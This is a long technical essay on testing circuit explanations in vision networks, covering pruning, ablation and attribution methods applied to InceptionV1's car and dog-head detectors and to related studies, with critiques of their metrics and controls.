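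Neuroscientists have run this kind of test on single cells, with mixed results. *Invariant visual object recognition* reports that some face-selective neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system, don't respond to a face whose parts have been rearranged, while others respond to eyes or a mouth alone. In *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces*, experimenters cut pictures of face-like objects into quarters and shuffled them. Face cells in monkeys still preferred these pictures to shuffled pictures of similar objects, but the preference was weaker. A unit in InceptionV1 could also depend partly on arrangement, so the size of the drop matters more than whether there is one.

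For dog heads, the experimenter would move a left-facing head to the right of its neck without turning it round. Whichever of 4b:429 and 4b:443 responds to left-facing heads with necks should become much less active, while 4b:418, which responds to heads facing either way, should change little. If the head-with-neck unit stayed as active as before, the one-sided kernels would have little influence on what it detects.

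## How much survives when only the circuit is kept

One way to measure how much of the car detector's behaviour comes from the windows, wheels and car-body units is to delete all other connections into the detector (4c:447) and compare its activations before and after. If the three units explain the detector, its activation should still rise and fall across photographs much as it does in the full network. Rearranging the parts of a picture instead tests whether the detector depends on their layout.

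Hamblin and colleagues used the car detector to motivate this kind of test. They questioned the choice of the three kernels and asked how much of the detector's original activation profile survives when only those kernels are kept. They also pointed out that if a car detector is explained by a wheel detector in the previous layer, the wheel detector still needs an explanation.

### Keeping one step or the whole path

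Testing the three kernels changes only one step of the network. Everything up to mixed4b stays as it is, and the car detector receives input only from 4b:237, 4b:373 and 4b:491. Explaining the wheel detector as well requires a circuit that runs back to the pixels, with every unit along the way reduced to a few connections. This test is harder because errors in early layers carry through to later ones.

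The one-step test cannot simply keep the published kernels, because they are expanded weights that do not exist as such in the network. The test would instead keep the 72 weights from the three units to the branch's 24 intermediate units, along with the car detector's own 600 weights, and set the other 12,216 weights into the intermediate units to zero. The ReLU at the bottleneck would then act on sums of three inputs instead of 512. An intermediate unit that is normally off on photographs of cars, because some other input inhibits it, could turn on and add something to the car detector that it never adds in the full network.

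Setting inputs to zero can also shift the unit's activation on every image. If the inputs outside the circuit add about 2 to the car detector's sum on every photograph, deleting them has about the same effect as lowering the bias by 2, and the unit may stop firing for most cars. Researchers can avoid this by replacing each deleted input with its average, by adjusting the bias afterwards, or by using a score that ignores constant shifts. The choice affects the result, so a figure for how much survives is hard to interpret unless the method is stated.

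### Pruning a network down to one unit

Hamblin and colleagues took on the harsher version, with circuits that run back to the pixels. Let $f(\theta; x)$ be a unit's activation on image *x* in the full network, whose parameters are $\theta$, and let $\bar\theta$ be the parameters after pruning. They look for the pruned network that changes the unit's activations least over *n* images while keeping at most $\kappa$ parameters:

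$$\min_{\bar\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|\, f(\theta; x_i) - f(\bar\theta; x_i)\,\big| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \bar\theta \rVert_0 \le \kappa, \quad \bar\theta_j \in \{\theta_j,\, 0\}$$

Because the network is not retrained after pruning, every parameter either keeps its trained value or becomes zero, so whatever remains was already in the network. Pruning for efficiency, by contrast, usually alternates with retraining, which could build a new circuit.

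They delete whole kernels rather than single weights, since a kernel corresponds to one line in a circuit diagram. Trying every combination is impossible, because there are about 4 × 10⁴³ ways to choose 13 kernels from 12,864. So they score each kernel separately and keep the ones with the highest scores. Their preferred score, ActGrad, estimates how much the unit would change if a kernel's output were zero:

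$$S_j = \frac{1}{HW} \sum_{p} \left|\, a_j(p)\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j(p)} \right|$$

Here $a_j(p)$ is the amount that kernel *j* adds at position *p* of an *H* × *W* grid, and the derivative measures how a small change in that amount affects the target unit. The absolute value counts inhibition as much as excitation, so a windows kernel that adds 2 in some places and subtracts 2 in others doesn't score zero. A kernel that adds the same amount everywhere also scores highly, although it acts only as a bias.

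They compared ActGrad with two other gradient-based scores (SNIP and FORCE), the average size of a kernel's weights, and random choice. SNIP multiplies weights rather than activations by their gradients. FORCE prunes in ten rounds and recalculates the scores after each, because a kernel's importance may change once most of the network is gone.

The experiment covered AlexNet, VGG11, Inception, ResNet18 and a second AlexNet with extra training that pushed many of its kernels towards zero. Hamblin and colleagues drew 60 units at random from the third convolutional layer onwards in each network. They scored the kernels on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, two per category, and built circuits at 13 sizes, from 99 percent of the kernels that could affect the unit down to 0.1 percent. They measured success by the absolute correlation between the unit's activations in the full network and in the circuit.

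### Some units survive on very little

The three gradient-based scores did about equally well, with ActGrad slightly ahead in places, and all three beat weight size in every network. This matters for the car account because Olah and colleagues chose their three inputs by weight size. But the comparison covers all the layers behind a unit, and a kernel several layers back can be large because it feeds other units. A kernel that leads directly into 4c:447 feeds only that unit, so weight size is probably a better guide to the last step than to the whole path, though it still ignores how often each input fires.

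Hamblin and colleagues then pruned circuits for all 896 units in the last three convolutional layers of both AlexNets. In the specially trained one, every unit's correlation stayed above 0.99 when they kept half of its kernels. When they kept about a fifth or fewer, some units held up and others deteriorated quickly. A few were still well preserved with 0.1 percent of their kernels.

Some of the smallest circuits failed because no unbroken path was left from the image to the unit. In the specially trained AlexNet, this happened to 6 percent of circuits that kept 1 percent of the kernels, 30 percent of those that kept 0.5 percent, and 81 percent of those that kept 0.1 percent. Hamblin and colleagues counted the correlation of such circuits as zero. A more careful search might have kept a path open, so these zeros don't show that the unit needs more kernels.

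A correlation measured in one unit therefore may not hold for another. The Inception results come from units chosen at random, and there is no separate figure for the car detector or the dog-head units.

The method also affects which kernels end up in a circuit. With 10 percent of kernels kept, the ActGrad circuits for 20 units of the specially trained AlexNet contained nearly all the first-layer kernels. After Hamblin and colleagues rescaled the scores within each layer, the circuits contained 35 to 60 percent of the first-layer kernels. The rescaling made some units better preserved and others worse, so neither version was clearly the right circuit.

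### The magenta dot

Unit 56 of AlexNet's third convolutional layer shows the method at its best. Hamblin and colleagues reduced the 12,864 kernels behind it to 13 and still got activations that correlated highly with the original ones. A single diagram can show the whole reduced circuit, back to the pixels. By following its strongest connections, they found that the circuit apparently detects a magenta dot slightly right of the centre of its field of view.

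The unit's feature visualization had suggested something much more complicated than a magenta dot. Perhaps the unit really is a dot detector, and the visualization shows elaborate patterns because the optimization can add anything that raises the activation slightly. Or the circuit may capture the unit's response to ordinary photographs, which depends mostly on whether they contain a patch of magenta, but lose a more complex pattern that the full unit also detects. Testing the full unit and the circuit-only version on plain magenta dots, and then on images with the complex pattern but no magenta, would help distinguish these explanations.

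If a third-layer unit can look more complicated than it is, so can a "wheels" unit in mixed4b. A keep-only circuit for 4b:373 might turn out to respond to a dark curve above a grey patch. The car account would then describe the connections correctly but overstate what one of the units detects.

### What a correlation of 0.9 leaves out

Correlations are easy to overrate. The square of a correlation is the share of the variance in one quantity that a linear function of the other explains, so a correlation of 0.9 leaves 19 percent of the variance in the unit's activation unexplained. The typical error is then 44 percent of the activation's standard deviation, and at a correlation of 0.99 it is still 14 percent.

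Correlation is also unaffected by scale and constant shifts, and taking its absolute value removes direction as well. A circuit whose activations are half the original plus 5 gets a perfect score, as does one whose activations fall linearly as the original's rise. Hamblin and colleagues reason that the original activations are easy to recover from the circuit's. Someone analysing the unit can do this, but the next layer of the network makes no such correction. A constant shift can change whether the sum is above zero, and therefore whether the unit fires.

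The choice of photographs matters even more for an object detector. About ten of ImageNet's 1,000 categories are kinds of car, such as convertibles and minivans, so a set with two photographs per category contains only about 20 labelled as cars, plus some with cars in the background. In an invented example, a car detector's sum is 5 on each of 20 photographs of cars, and it averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1 on the other 1,980.

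| Circuit | Photographs without a car | Photographs of cars | Correlation with the full unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses every car | exactly right | always 0 | 0.89 |
| Gets only cars right | always 0 | exactly right | 0.45 |

The circuit that misses every car has a correlation of almost 0.9, while the one that perfectly separates cars from everything else has half that. Most of the variance comes from small differences among photographs that have nothing to do with cars. A parts account isn't meant to explain those differences, so the correlation can neither confirm nor refute it. A useful test of the car account would include many photographs of cars and of things that resemble them, and report the error on each group separately.

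Hamblin and colleagues also used the same 2,000 photographs to choose the kernels and to measure the correlation. With so many images the bias is probably small, but measuring the correlation on new photographs would have removed the doubt.

### Splitting a unit by what excites it

Hamblin and colleagues also used the same scores to find the part of a circuit that matters for particular images. They tried this on unit 9 of the last convolutional layer in the specially trained AlexNet, a unit that responds to terrier faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. If both kinds of image excited the unit because they share some hidden pattern, a circuit that preserved its response to terriers should also preserve its response to the cylinders. If superposition had instead put two unrelated features into one unit, the circuits for the two features should be separable.

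They scored the kernels once using only terrier images and once using only metal images, and built circuits of 70 sizes, from 50 percent of the kernels down to 0.5 percent. As the circuits shrank, each one preserved the response to the kind of image used to score its kernels much longer than the response to the other kind. The two circuits largely shared their first-layer kernels and diverged in later layers.

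As a control, they mixed the terrier and metal images, split them randomly into two halves, and extracted a circuit for each half. These two circuits shared most of their kernels, and each preserved the other half's responses about as well as its own. This rules out the possibility that any two sets of images would yield separate circuits. They also report separate circuits for monkey faces and written text in a unit that responds to both.

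The same experiment could test the dog-head account, with left-facing and right-facing heads in place of terriers and metal. If 4b:418 combines two cases, the circuit for left-facing heads should run through the left-facing units and lose the response to right-facing heads. If it is a jumble detector, each circuit should keep both responses. A clean split would support the claim that the network handles the two directions separately, but it wouldn't distinguish a union over cases from a polysemantic unit, since the terrier-and-metal unit splits just as cleanly.

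In this work, the closest example to a parts account is a detector of concentric circles in AlexNet's fourth layer. Hamblin and colleagues showed it quarter-circle arcs of different sizes and orientations, then extracted a circuit for one arc that strongly activated it. The circuit kept its response to arcs of that orientation at every size but lost its response to other orientations. A circuit extracted for an arc of another orientation responded to arcs of that second orientation and not the first. The two circuits shared less than a tenth of their kernels.

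They also found that right-angled corners inhibit the detector and that circuits for corners of different orientations are separate too. The unit seems to add evidence from arcs and subtract evidence from corners, which would help it tell circles from squares. Unlike the published car account, this account is based on running the parts alone and recording what they do.

### Circuits for whole categories

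Later studies have mostly pruned networks to isolate the circuit for an output category instead of a unit in the middle. Andrade and Konkle (2025), in *Isolating sparse, category-computing circuits in deep neural networks*, extracted a circuit for each of AlexNet's 1,000 output units. They scored every weight by activation times gradient, averaged over images, and found that four images per category were enough for a stable ranking. They then removed weights, starting with the lowest-scoring, until the circuit's performance dropped below a threshold.

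Andrade and Konkle measure performance with circuit substitution accuracy. The circuit supplies the score for its own category, and the full network supplies the scores for the other 999. The measure is the rate at which the network then correctly chooses the category, minus the rate at which it chooses the category for images of something else. Because pruning can shift a unit's scores up or down overall, they also refit a single number, the output unit's bias.

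On 30 new images per category, the circuits averaged 47.5 percent, compared with 52.3 percent for the unpruned network. Andrade and Konkle report an average sparsity of 45.3 percent but don't specify whether that is the share of weights kept or removed. Either way, the circuits contain roughly half the network's weights. The standard deviation of 16 percentage points again suggests large differences between targets.

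Two related studies found much smaller circuits. In *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks*, Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle (2025) needed a median of 5 percent of the connections to reach 85 percent of the unpruned score. As they removed connections, the score first rose, often above that of the full network, and peaked at a median of 188 percent of the unpruned score with 13.3 percent of the connections left. They suggest that the full network must use inhibition to manage competing pathways, and that pruning removes the interference.

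Andrade, Vaziri and Alvarez (2026), in *Excitation-inhibition balanced pruning yields sparse, accurate category computing circuits*, pruned positive and negative connections separately to keep the two in balance. Their circuits use 6 percent of the network and are 2 percent more accurate than the original. They keep about 93 percent of the weights in the first layer but only 5.2 percent in layer 6, where the typical connection belongs to 3 of the 1,000 circuits.

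A circuit that reaches 188 percent of the original's score behaves differently from the original. It may be a better detector of its category, but a parts account has to explain how the existing unit works, including its mistakes. If the full network confuses a minivan with an ambulance, a faithful circuit should too. Measuring against the correct label gives a higher score to a circuit that drops whatever caused the confusion. Refitting the bias can also raise accuracy by itself, so the unpruned unit should get the same adjustment before the comparison.

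Preserving a category decision is also easier than preserving an activation, because a category's score can change greatly without affecting the decision as long as it stays the highest. These figures show how much of AlexNet a decision requires, but a circuit that preserves the decision might preserve its units' activations poorly.

### Circuits that change with the example images

Activation-based scores depend on the images used to calculate them. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that replacing a few images with others of the same kind can change the resulting circuit considerably. Inspecting the weights of 4c:447 avoids this problem because they are the same whatever the images, but measuring how much each input contributes in practice does not.

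Their remedy is to repeat the search many times and keep only the units it selects consistently. They start with 50 images of a category. For each repetition, they delete each image with a probability of 0.6, which leaves about 20, then run an ordinary search on the rest and record which units it selects. After 1,000 repetitions, they include a unit in the circuit if the evidence shows that the search selects it more than 95 percent of the time. They certify a unit as outside the circuit if the search leaves it out that consistently. Otherwise, they reach no decision and also leave the unit out.

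This procedure comes with a guarantee. With deletion probability $p$ and threshold $\tau$, the decisions about certified units stay the same after any *r* changes to the set of images, where a change adds, removes or replaces one image and

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

For $\tau$ = 0.95 and $p$ = 0.6 the fraction is 1.17, which rounds down to 1, so the guarantee covers a change to one image out of 50. Covering more changes requires deleting more images each time, which leaves too few for the search unless the set is larger. With 1,000 images per category, Anani and colleagues could guarantee stability against 59 changes and still get better circuits than the ordinary search found.

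They tested circuits for 100 categories in ResNet-101 by setting every other unit to zero at the output of four stages of the network.

| Version of the network | Share of units kept | Accuracy on ImageNet photographs of the category |
|---|---|---|
| Full network | 100% | 78% |
| Best circuit from the ordinary search | 70% | 83% |
| Best certified circuit | 34% | 95% |

For the "digital watch" category, the units the procedure left undecided mostly responded to hands and wrists, while the certified units responded to watch faces and dials. Circuits made of every unit selected in more than half of the runs did worse than the certified circuits, so the strict threshold helps beyond averaging across runs. In a vision transformer, however, the peak accuracy of certified and ordinary circuits differed by at most about two percentage points.

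The accuracies count only photographs of the target category, so a circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100 percent. Setting the units outside a crocodile circuit to zero also removes much of the evidence for other categories, which makes the network more likely to answer "crocodile" whatever the picture shows. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that fool standard classifiers, the full network was right 7 percent of the time and the certified circuits 94 percent. Anani and colleagues take this as a sign that the circuits capture the concept better. But the circuits and the network give different answers for nearly all of these photographs, so the circuits explain poorly what the network does with them. The tests on ordinary ImageNet photographs used the same images that were used to find the circuits.

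Stability also doesn't guarantee relevance. If nearly every photograph of a tench shows an angler's fingers, a search will select units that respond to fingers whichever photographs it draws, and the procedure will certify them. Units that respond to roads could be certified for the car detector for the same reason.

### Connections in a vision transformer

Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, take more care over what replaces the deleted connections. Their method, Vi-CD, works on vision transformers, in which blocks of two kinds, attention heads and small networks called MLPs, each add their output to a running total that later blocks read. They treat each link from one block to a later one as a connection, called an edge, and define a circuit as a set of edges. A circuit $E_C$ is faithful if

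$$M(E) - M(E_C) \le \varepsilon$$

where *M* is performance on the task, *E* is the full set of edges and $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance.

For each photograph, they also use a version in which software has cut out the object and filled the gap with plausible background. Edges in the circuit carry the values they would have for the original photograph, and all other edges carry the values they would have for the edited version. If the object is a zebra, a circuit with no edges would leave the network responding as if the zebra weren't there, so the circuit's edges have to supply the evidence for it. This avoids the unnatural state that setting edges to zero creates, but the background still contributes to the network's response even when the circuit's edges don't carry that information.

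Vi-CD tests the edges one at a time and removes those that barely affect the category's score. In ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, the remaining circuits had fewer than 10 percent of the edges and still classified photographs of their category almost perfectly. They were about ten times smaller than equally accurate circuits from EAP-IG, the best of the faster methods tested, which uses gradients to estimate each edge's importance.

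Żukowska and colleagues repeated the search 20 times for each category, with a different sample of 128 photographs each time. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges in both divided by the number in either. For circuits of the same category, this overlap was between 0.6 and 0.8. At 0.7, two circuits of 200 edges share about 165. About a third of the edges (34.5 percent) appeared in at least 90 percent of the runs for a category. Using more photographs made the circuits more consistent.

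They interpret the differences as real redundancy, in which several partly overlapping circuits can do the same job. That is plausible, but the search itself could also produce such differences. Vi-CD removes edges one at a time, so an early choice between two similar edges can affect many later choices. Some of the variation must also come from the sample, since using more photographs gives more agreement.

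*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), a study of language models, formally defines this situation. It calls circuits non-unique when two different ones both stay within the tolerance $\varepsilon$, and strongly non-unique when those two also have little in common.

A car detector could easily meet the strong version. Suppose windows and wheels each add 3 to its sum and the bias is −2. On a photograph of a complete car, a circuit that keeps only the windows gives 1, and so does one that keeps only the wheels. Both circuits fire for every complete car, yet they share no connection. Passing a keep-only test would show that the three units in the car account are enough, but another set, such as headlights, shiny paint and road, might also pass. Finding out whether the detector needs its windows and wheels requires tests that remove them.

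### Faithful but unreadable

A faithful circuit is useful only if its description is short enough to understand, since the full network is perfectly faithful to itself. The circuits for whole categories are a small share of the network but still very large for a person to read. AlexNet has about 61 million weights, so a circuit that keeps 6 percent of them has more than three million. In ResNet-101, a certified circuit with 34 percent of the units that Anani and colleagues considered contains about 1,300 units, and each needs a name that stays accurate on new images.

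The vision transformer circuits look more manageable. The simplified version of ViT-B that Żukowska and colleagues use has about 2,000 edges, so a typical circuit has fewer than 200. But unlike a kernel between a wheel detector and a car detector, each edge carries 768 numbers for every image patch. The circuit shows which block sends these numbers to which other block, but not what they represent.

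Such a circuit can still be useful. Żukowska and colleagues looked for the edges through which words pasted onto a picture cause CLIP to name the word instead of the object. When they subtracted the typical effect of the text along those edges, the success rate of attacks with large text fell from 39.1 to 2.8 percent, while accuracy on clean pictures fell only from 57.0 to 55.8 percent. Doing the same to randomly chosen edges worked much less well. They found the edges that carry the text's effect without having to work out how the network recognizes text.

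*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) most carefully measures how large a category circuit has to be. Zhang uses DeiT-III, another vision transformer, and replaces everything outside the circuit with its average activation. The circuit has to reproduce the network's own decisions, right or wrong, because a circuit trained on correct labels can follow rules that the network doesn't use. Zhang measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If a circuit and its network agree on 90 percent of images and would agree on 50 percent by chance, kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8.

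Averaged over 100 categories, a circuit needed 15 percent of the network's 74,160 nodes (more than 11,000) to reach a kappa of about 0.69, which is still an imperfect copy of a single yes-or-no decision. The trained circuits matched their networks' decisions on about 90 percent of images, compared with at most 68 percent for random circuits of the same size.

In a further test, Zhang deleted 70 percent of the network's weights and then restored some of them. Restoring deleted weights in a category's own circuit undid 93 percent of the damage to that category, while restoring the same number in random sets of nodes or other categories' circuits undid at most 42 percent. So the circuits contain what the categories depend on, but they are far too large for anyone to read.

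Counting weights instead of nodes can make a circuit look simpler than it is. After removing 90 percent of the network's weights and retraining the rest, Zhang found circuits with about one-ninth as many weights as before but slightly more nodes, so a reader would have fewer connections to trace but no fewer nodes to interpret.

The car account, by contrast, is easy to understand, but nobody seems to have measured its faithfulness. The one-step test could do this by letting only the windows, wheels and car-body units vary, holding the other 509 inputs at their averages, and recording the response of 4c:447 to new photographs of cars, of vans and buses, and of scenes without vehicles. Repeating the test with random sets of three inputs would show how much of the response any three preserve.

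Repeating the test with the best 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 inputs would show how much the agreement improves with more inputs. If it were nearly complete with three, the parts account would describe most of the last step. If it kept improving up to 100, windows, wheels and car body would be only the largest of many contributions, and much of what makes the detector fire would come from connections that the account doesn't mention.

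## What happens when the parts are removed

Ablation tests whether a detector's response needs the parts of its circuit. An experimenter switches the parts off, leaves everything else running and records what changes. This differs from running the circuit alone, which tests whether the parts are enough to produce the response. In the invented examples below, the named parts and all the other inputs each add a fixed amount to a detector's sum on a photograph of a car.

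| Detector | From the parts | From other inputs | Bias | Normal activation | Parts removed | Only parts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the parts | 5 | 0 | −3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Needs parts and other inputs together | 5 | 5 | −8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Fires on either | 5 | 5 | −3 | 7 | 2 | 2 |

If a detector fires only when both the parts and its other inputs are active, removing the parts stops it from firing, even though the other inputs supply half the excitation. This could be mistaken for proof that the parts explain the detector. A detector that fires when either group is active keeps firing after the parts are removed, even though the parts alone are enough to make it fire.

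*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) scores the two properties separately, as faithfulness and completeness. Let *m* be some measure of performance, *M* the full network, *C* the circuit and ∅ the network with everything ablated. Then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

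A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, because nothing should remain once the circuit is removed. The detector that fires on either group scores 2/7, or about 0.29, on both measures.

A circuit can be necessary for a network's performance without being sufficient on its own. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that a network reduced to a circuit scored about as badly as one reduced to the same number of random features. Adding back the most active 3 to 4 percent of the other features restored nearly all of the full network's score. When the random features replaced the circuit, the score stayed low no matter how many other features were added back.

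### The right-facing head and neck

Olah showed an ablation of part of the dog-head circuit in a lecture on 15 June 2020, for a tutorial at the computer vision conference CVPR. He used it to answer the question of how the researchers knew they weren't fooling themselves. According to his slide, removing the right-facing head-and-neck detector makes the model misclassify animals facing right.

The slide's text includes no accuracy figures from before or after the parts were removed, no number of photographs and no comparison. The figures elsewhere in the slides are about the wider project. The team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, with about 80 percent coverage in early vision.

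Even without a number, the result suggests that the direct routes, which bypass the left- and right-facing units, don't supply nearly all the evidence for a head. If they did, removing one directional unit should change little. But a misclassification doesn't show that much evidence was lost. The network has so many dog categories that a small loss could make it label a malamute as a husky while still recognizing a dog's head.

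The most obvious missing control is a test on animals facing left. Mirroring every photograph would provide one while keeping the animals, fur and backgrounds the same. Removing the right-facing detector should then make the network worse at classifying the right-facing version of each photograph but not the left-facing one, and removing the left-facing detector should do the reverse. If removing the right-facing detector reduced accuracy equally on both versions, the unit would matter to the network, but it would be wrong to call it a right-facing detector.

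Any large disturbance can cause errors, so another control is to remove something else of the same size. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) does this for whole blocks of a vision network, using disturbances that match the ablation in overall size and position but are unrelated to what the block computed. A simple version for a single unit would be to remove an equally active unit that has nothing to do with animals.

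With these controls, the experiment would show that the network uses the detector as its name suggests, but it would reveal little about how the detector is built. To learn that, the experimenter would have to remove the head units 4a:222 and 4a:308 and record the head-with-neck units they feed, 4b:429 and 4b:443.

### Finding the car circuit from photographs

Rajaram and colleagues did more with the car circuit. They developed a method called cross-layer attribution, first presented at a workshop in 2023, which searches for a circuit using only a set of example images. For a unit *m* in one layer and a unit *n* in the next, the score is

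$$A_{mn} = \operatorname*{mean}_{x}\; |a_m(x)| \cdot \frac{\partial \lVert a_n(x) \rVert_2}{\partial a_m(x)}$$

Here $a_m(x)$ is the activation of *m* on image *x*, and $\lVert a_n(x) \rVert_2$ is the overall strength of *n*'s response, the square root of the sum of its squared activations. The score is high if *m* fires on these images and a small increase in *m* would strengthen *n*'s response.

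The search then picks *k* units in each layer. In the earliest layer, it takes the *k* units with the highest total scores to the whole next layer. In each later layer, it takes the *k* units whose links from the units already chosen have the highest total scores. It then sweeps backwards and forwards through the layers, choosing each layer's units again by their links to units in the current circuit, until nothing changes.

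This procedure can choose a set that isn't the best. Suppose *k* is 1, and unit A has scores of 4, 3 and 2 to the three units of the next layer, while unit B has 0, 7 and 1. A has the higher total, 9 against 8, so the search starts with A, picks the unit that A scores 4 with, and stops, leaving the strongest link, B's 7, out of the circuit.

For the car circuit, Rajaram and colleagues used 100 photographs (25 each of cabs, minivans, pickups and sports cars) and five units per layer in mixed4b, mixed4c and mixed4d. The search returned all four units of the 2020 account: the window, wheel and car-body detectors in mixed4b, and 4c:447. The other eleven units also responded selectively to car features.

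The search was given no information about which unit was the car detector or what its parts were. Five units drawn at random from the 512 in mixed4b would include the three named parts about once in two million draws, so the agreement isn't due to chance.

### How independent the confirmation is

The agreement is less convincing as independent evidence because the gradient in the score comes from the same weights that Olah and colleagues examined. The score is roughly activation times weight, so the three parts, chosen in 2020 for their large weights, were already likely to score high.

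The high scores from the run indicate that the windows, wheels and car-body units fire on photographs of cars, which the weights alone couldn't show.

There is no such support for the signs in the kernels. The score keeps the sign of the gradient, so a unit that mostly inhibits the next layer gets a negative score and drops out of the search. A unit that excites from the top of a kernel and inhibits from the bottom gets a single score for both effects, so the search could have returned the same four units if windows and wheels had swapped positions.

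The eleven additional units suggest that the 2020 account was incomplete. Four of them are car-selective units in mixed4c, so the network's evidence for cars does not all pass through 4c:447. The two in mixed4b may be parts of the car detector that the account left out. The car-selective units in mixed4d are in some tension with Olah and colleagues' description of the car feature in that layer as spread over units that mainly detect dogs, though both kinds of unit could exist there.

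The case for missing parts is the weaker of the two, because the search has to return five units per layer even if three would be enough. Rajaram and colleagues list this fixed number as a limitation. The search also ranks mixed4b units by their links to all five chosen units of mixed4c, so the extra two might feed the neighbours of 4c:447 and hardly affect 4c:447 itself. They respond to cars partly because the search used photographs of cars, whereas the 2020 work identified car units from the weights, without any images.

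The choice of five also matters because the car circuit is very small. Rajaram and colleagues found that circuits of successive sizes shared at least 85 percent of their combined units, but that very small circuits depended more on the chosen size.

### Removing the car circuit

Rajaram and colleagues also ablated the car circuit in the ordinary InceptionV1. On photographs of sports cars, they replaced the activations entering every path of the circuit with those from a random photograph in the banana category. They measured the change in the network's output probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. Ablating the circuit found by cross-layer attribution changed the output more than ablating circuits chosen by weight size, by attribution to the car categories, or at random.

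So the network does use these units to recognize sports cars. The comparison between methods is less informative, because activation times gradient estimates how much the output would change if a unit were set to zero, so a ranking based on it should do well in an ablation. The divergence also measures any change in the output, whether the network stopped recognizing the car or changed its predictions about something else.

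This is the closest published test of the car account by ablation, but it does not directly test the account's main claim, that three particular units make 4c:447 fire. It removes fifteen units together and records the network's output. Testing the claim would require removing those three units and recording the activation of 4c:447. There appears to be no published result of that kind.

### Composite images with known parts

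Rajaram and colleagues ran their more detailed ablations on a network built for the purpose. Each picture in their dataset, CatFish, shows two objects from different ImageNet categories, such as a tabby cat and pajamas. The objects appear in non-overlapping 100-by-100-pixel patches on a plain 300-by-300-pixel background. Ten categories combine into 20 pairs, and each pair is a separate class with 3,000 training pictures. The network has to recognize the tabby before it can output "tabby-pajama", so the experimenters know one of the intermediate concepts it must use.

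They trained InceptionV1 further on these pictures and searched the last three layers for a circuit for each concept. The search used 25 pictures per concept, each showing the concept twice, such as two tabbies.

The researchers removed each circuit with a procedure called edge pruning. They ran the network normally and saved its activations. On a second run, they set the circuit's units in the first of the three layers to zero and computed the next layer. They then restored every unit in that layer outside the circuit to its saved value, so the change affected only the circuit's own units, and let the network finish. This cut only the links between the circuit's units in those two layers.

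| How they chose the units | Effect on categories that contain the concept |
|---|---|
| At random | negligible |
| Largest weights | negligible |
| Strongest activations | substantial loss of accuracy |
| Cross-layer attribution | much larger loss of accuracy |

Accuracy on the other categories rose slightly because the network gave fewer wrong answers containing the removed concept. The damage was also specific. After Rajaram and colleagues cut the sports-car circuit and showed the network a sports car with a loafer, it still recognized the loafer but not the car, so it was about equally likely to choose any category that included a loafer.

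The negligible effect of the weight-based circuits may not count against the 2020 accounts, which also chose units by weight but did so differently. Olah and colleagues started from one unit that they had identified as a car detector and ranked its inputs by weight. Rajaram and colleagues describe their baseline as choosing the units with the largest weights in each layer. Weights don't depend on the pictures, so without a target unit this ranking would give the same circuit for tabbies as for joysticks. Many of the chosen units would already output zero on a picture of a tabby, so setting them to zero would change nothing.

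The experiment gives a good reason not to choose units by weight size without checking that they fire. It is weaker evidence about 4c:447, because further training on CatFish may have changed the weights, and a task made of separable concepts may have encouraged separable circuits. The last three layers also come after mixed4c. Each tabby or sports car appears whole, so the experiment tests whether the network combines objects into pairs, not whether it combines windows and wheels into a car.

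The method also works on a network without such special training. CLIP can misread a traffic light if someone pastes the name of the opposite colour onto the picture. Rajaram and colleagues found the units that respond to the text and removed them. This cut 6 percent of the connections in one layer and raised accuracy on these pictures from 3 to 87 percent.

### Many small circuits for one photograph

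Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, use ablation both to find circuits and to test them. For a given photograph, they start from each unit whose activation is in the top 1 percent of its activations across the dataset. They set that unit to zero and see which units in the next layer lose the most activation. They count a link only if enough of the photographs that most strongly activate one unit also most strongly activate the other. Repeating this layer by layer gives a circuit for each starting unit, often more than ten for one photograph. In ResNet-50, the same circuit appeared for tanks, minibuses and moving vans, and its units seemed to respond to wheels.

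The researchers then set all the units in a photograph's circuits to zero and compared the damage with what happened when they removed the same number of other units. The table gives the raw score, before conversion to a probability, averaged over 100 photographs.

| Network | Nothing removed | Random units removed | Units outside the circuits removed | Circuits removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 17.17 | 15.66 | 16.12 | 6.41 |
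| ResNet-101 | 17.46 | 13.80 | 14.58 | 6.18 |
| VGG-19 | 20.94 | 19.03 | 19.93 | 12.93 |
| MobileNetV3 | 17.34 | 15.01 | 15.88 | 12.95 |

Removing the circuits lowered the score by 8.6 on average, compared with 2.4 for random units. For three transformer-based networks, Kwon and colleagues measured accuracy instead. It fell from 73.6 to 39.7 percent when they removed the circuits and to 72.8 percent when they removed random units. Without the circuits, one of these networks, ViT, still classified 58 percent of photographs correctly, while another, Swin, classified only 37 percent correctly.

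These controls, which the CVPR slide lacks, don't account for how active the removed units are. The circuits begin with units that are unusually active on the photograph, so zeroing them probably deletes much more activation than zeroing the same number of random units. Some of the difference may come from how much activation was removed rather than which units were removed. A control matched for activation would separate these effects.

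Kwon and colleagues conclude that the circuits are complete as well as faithful, because removing units outside them has little effect. But that test removes only as many outside units as the circuit contains and leaves the rest of the network running, so it doesn't show that the circuits would be enough on their own.

In ResNet-50, loosening the criterion for a link brought in more units but hardly increased the damage. Kwon and colleagues suspect that only a small part of the network is active for any one photograph. If the same is true of InceptionV1, a short account of the car detector could be fairly accurate for one photograph of a car, but the next photograph might need a different short account.

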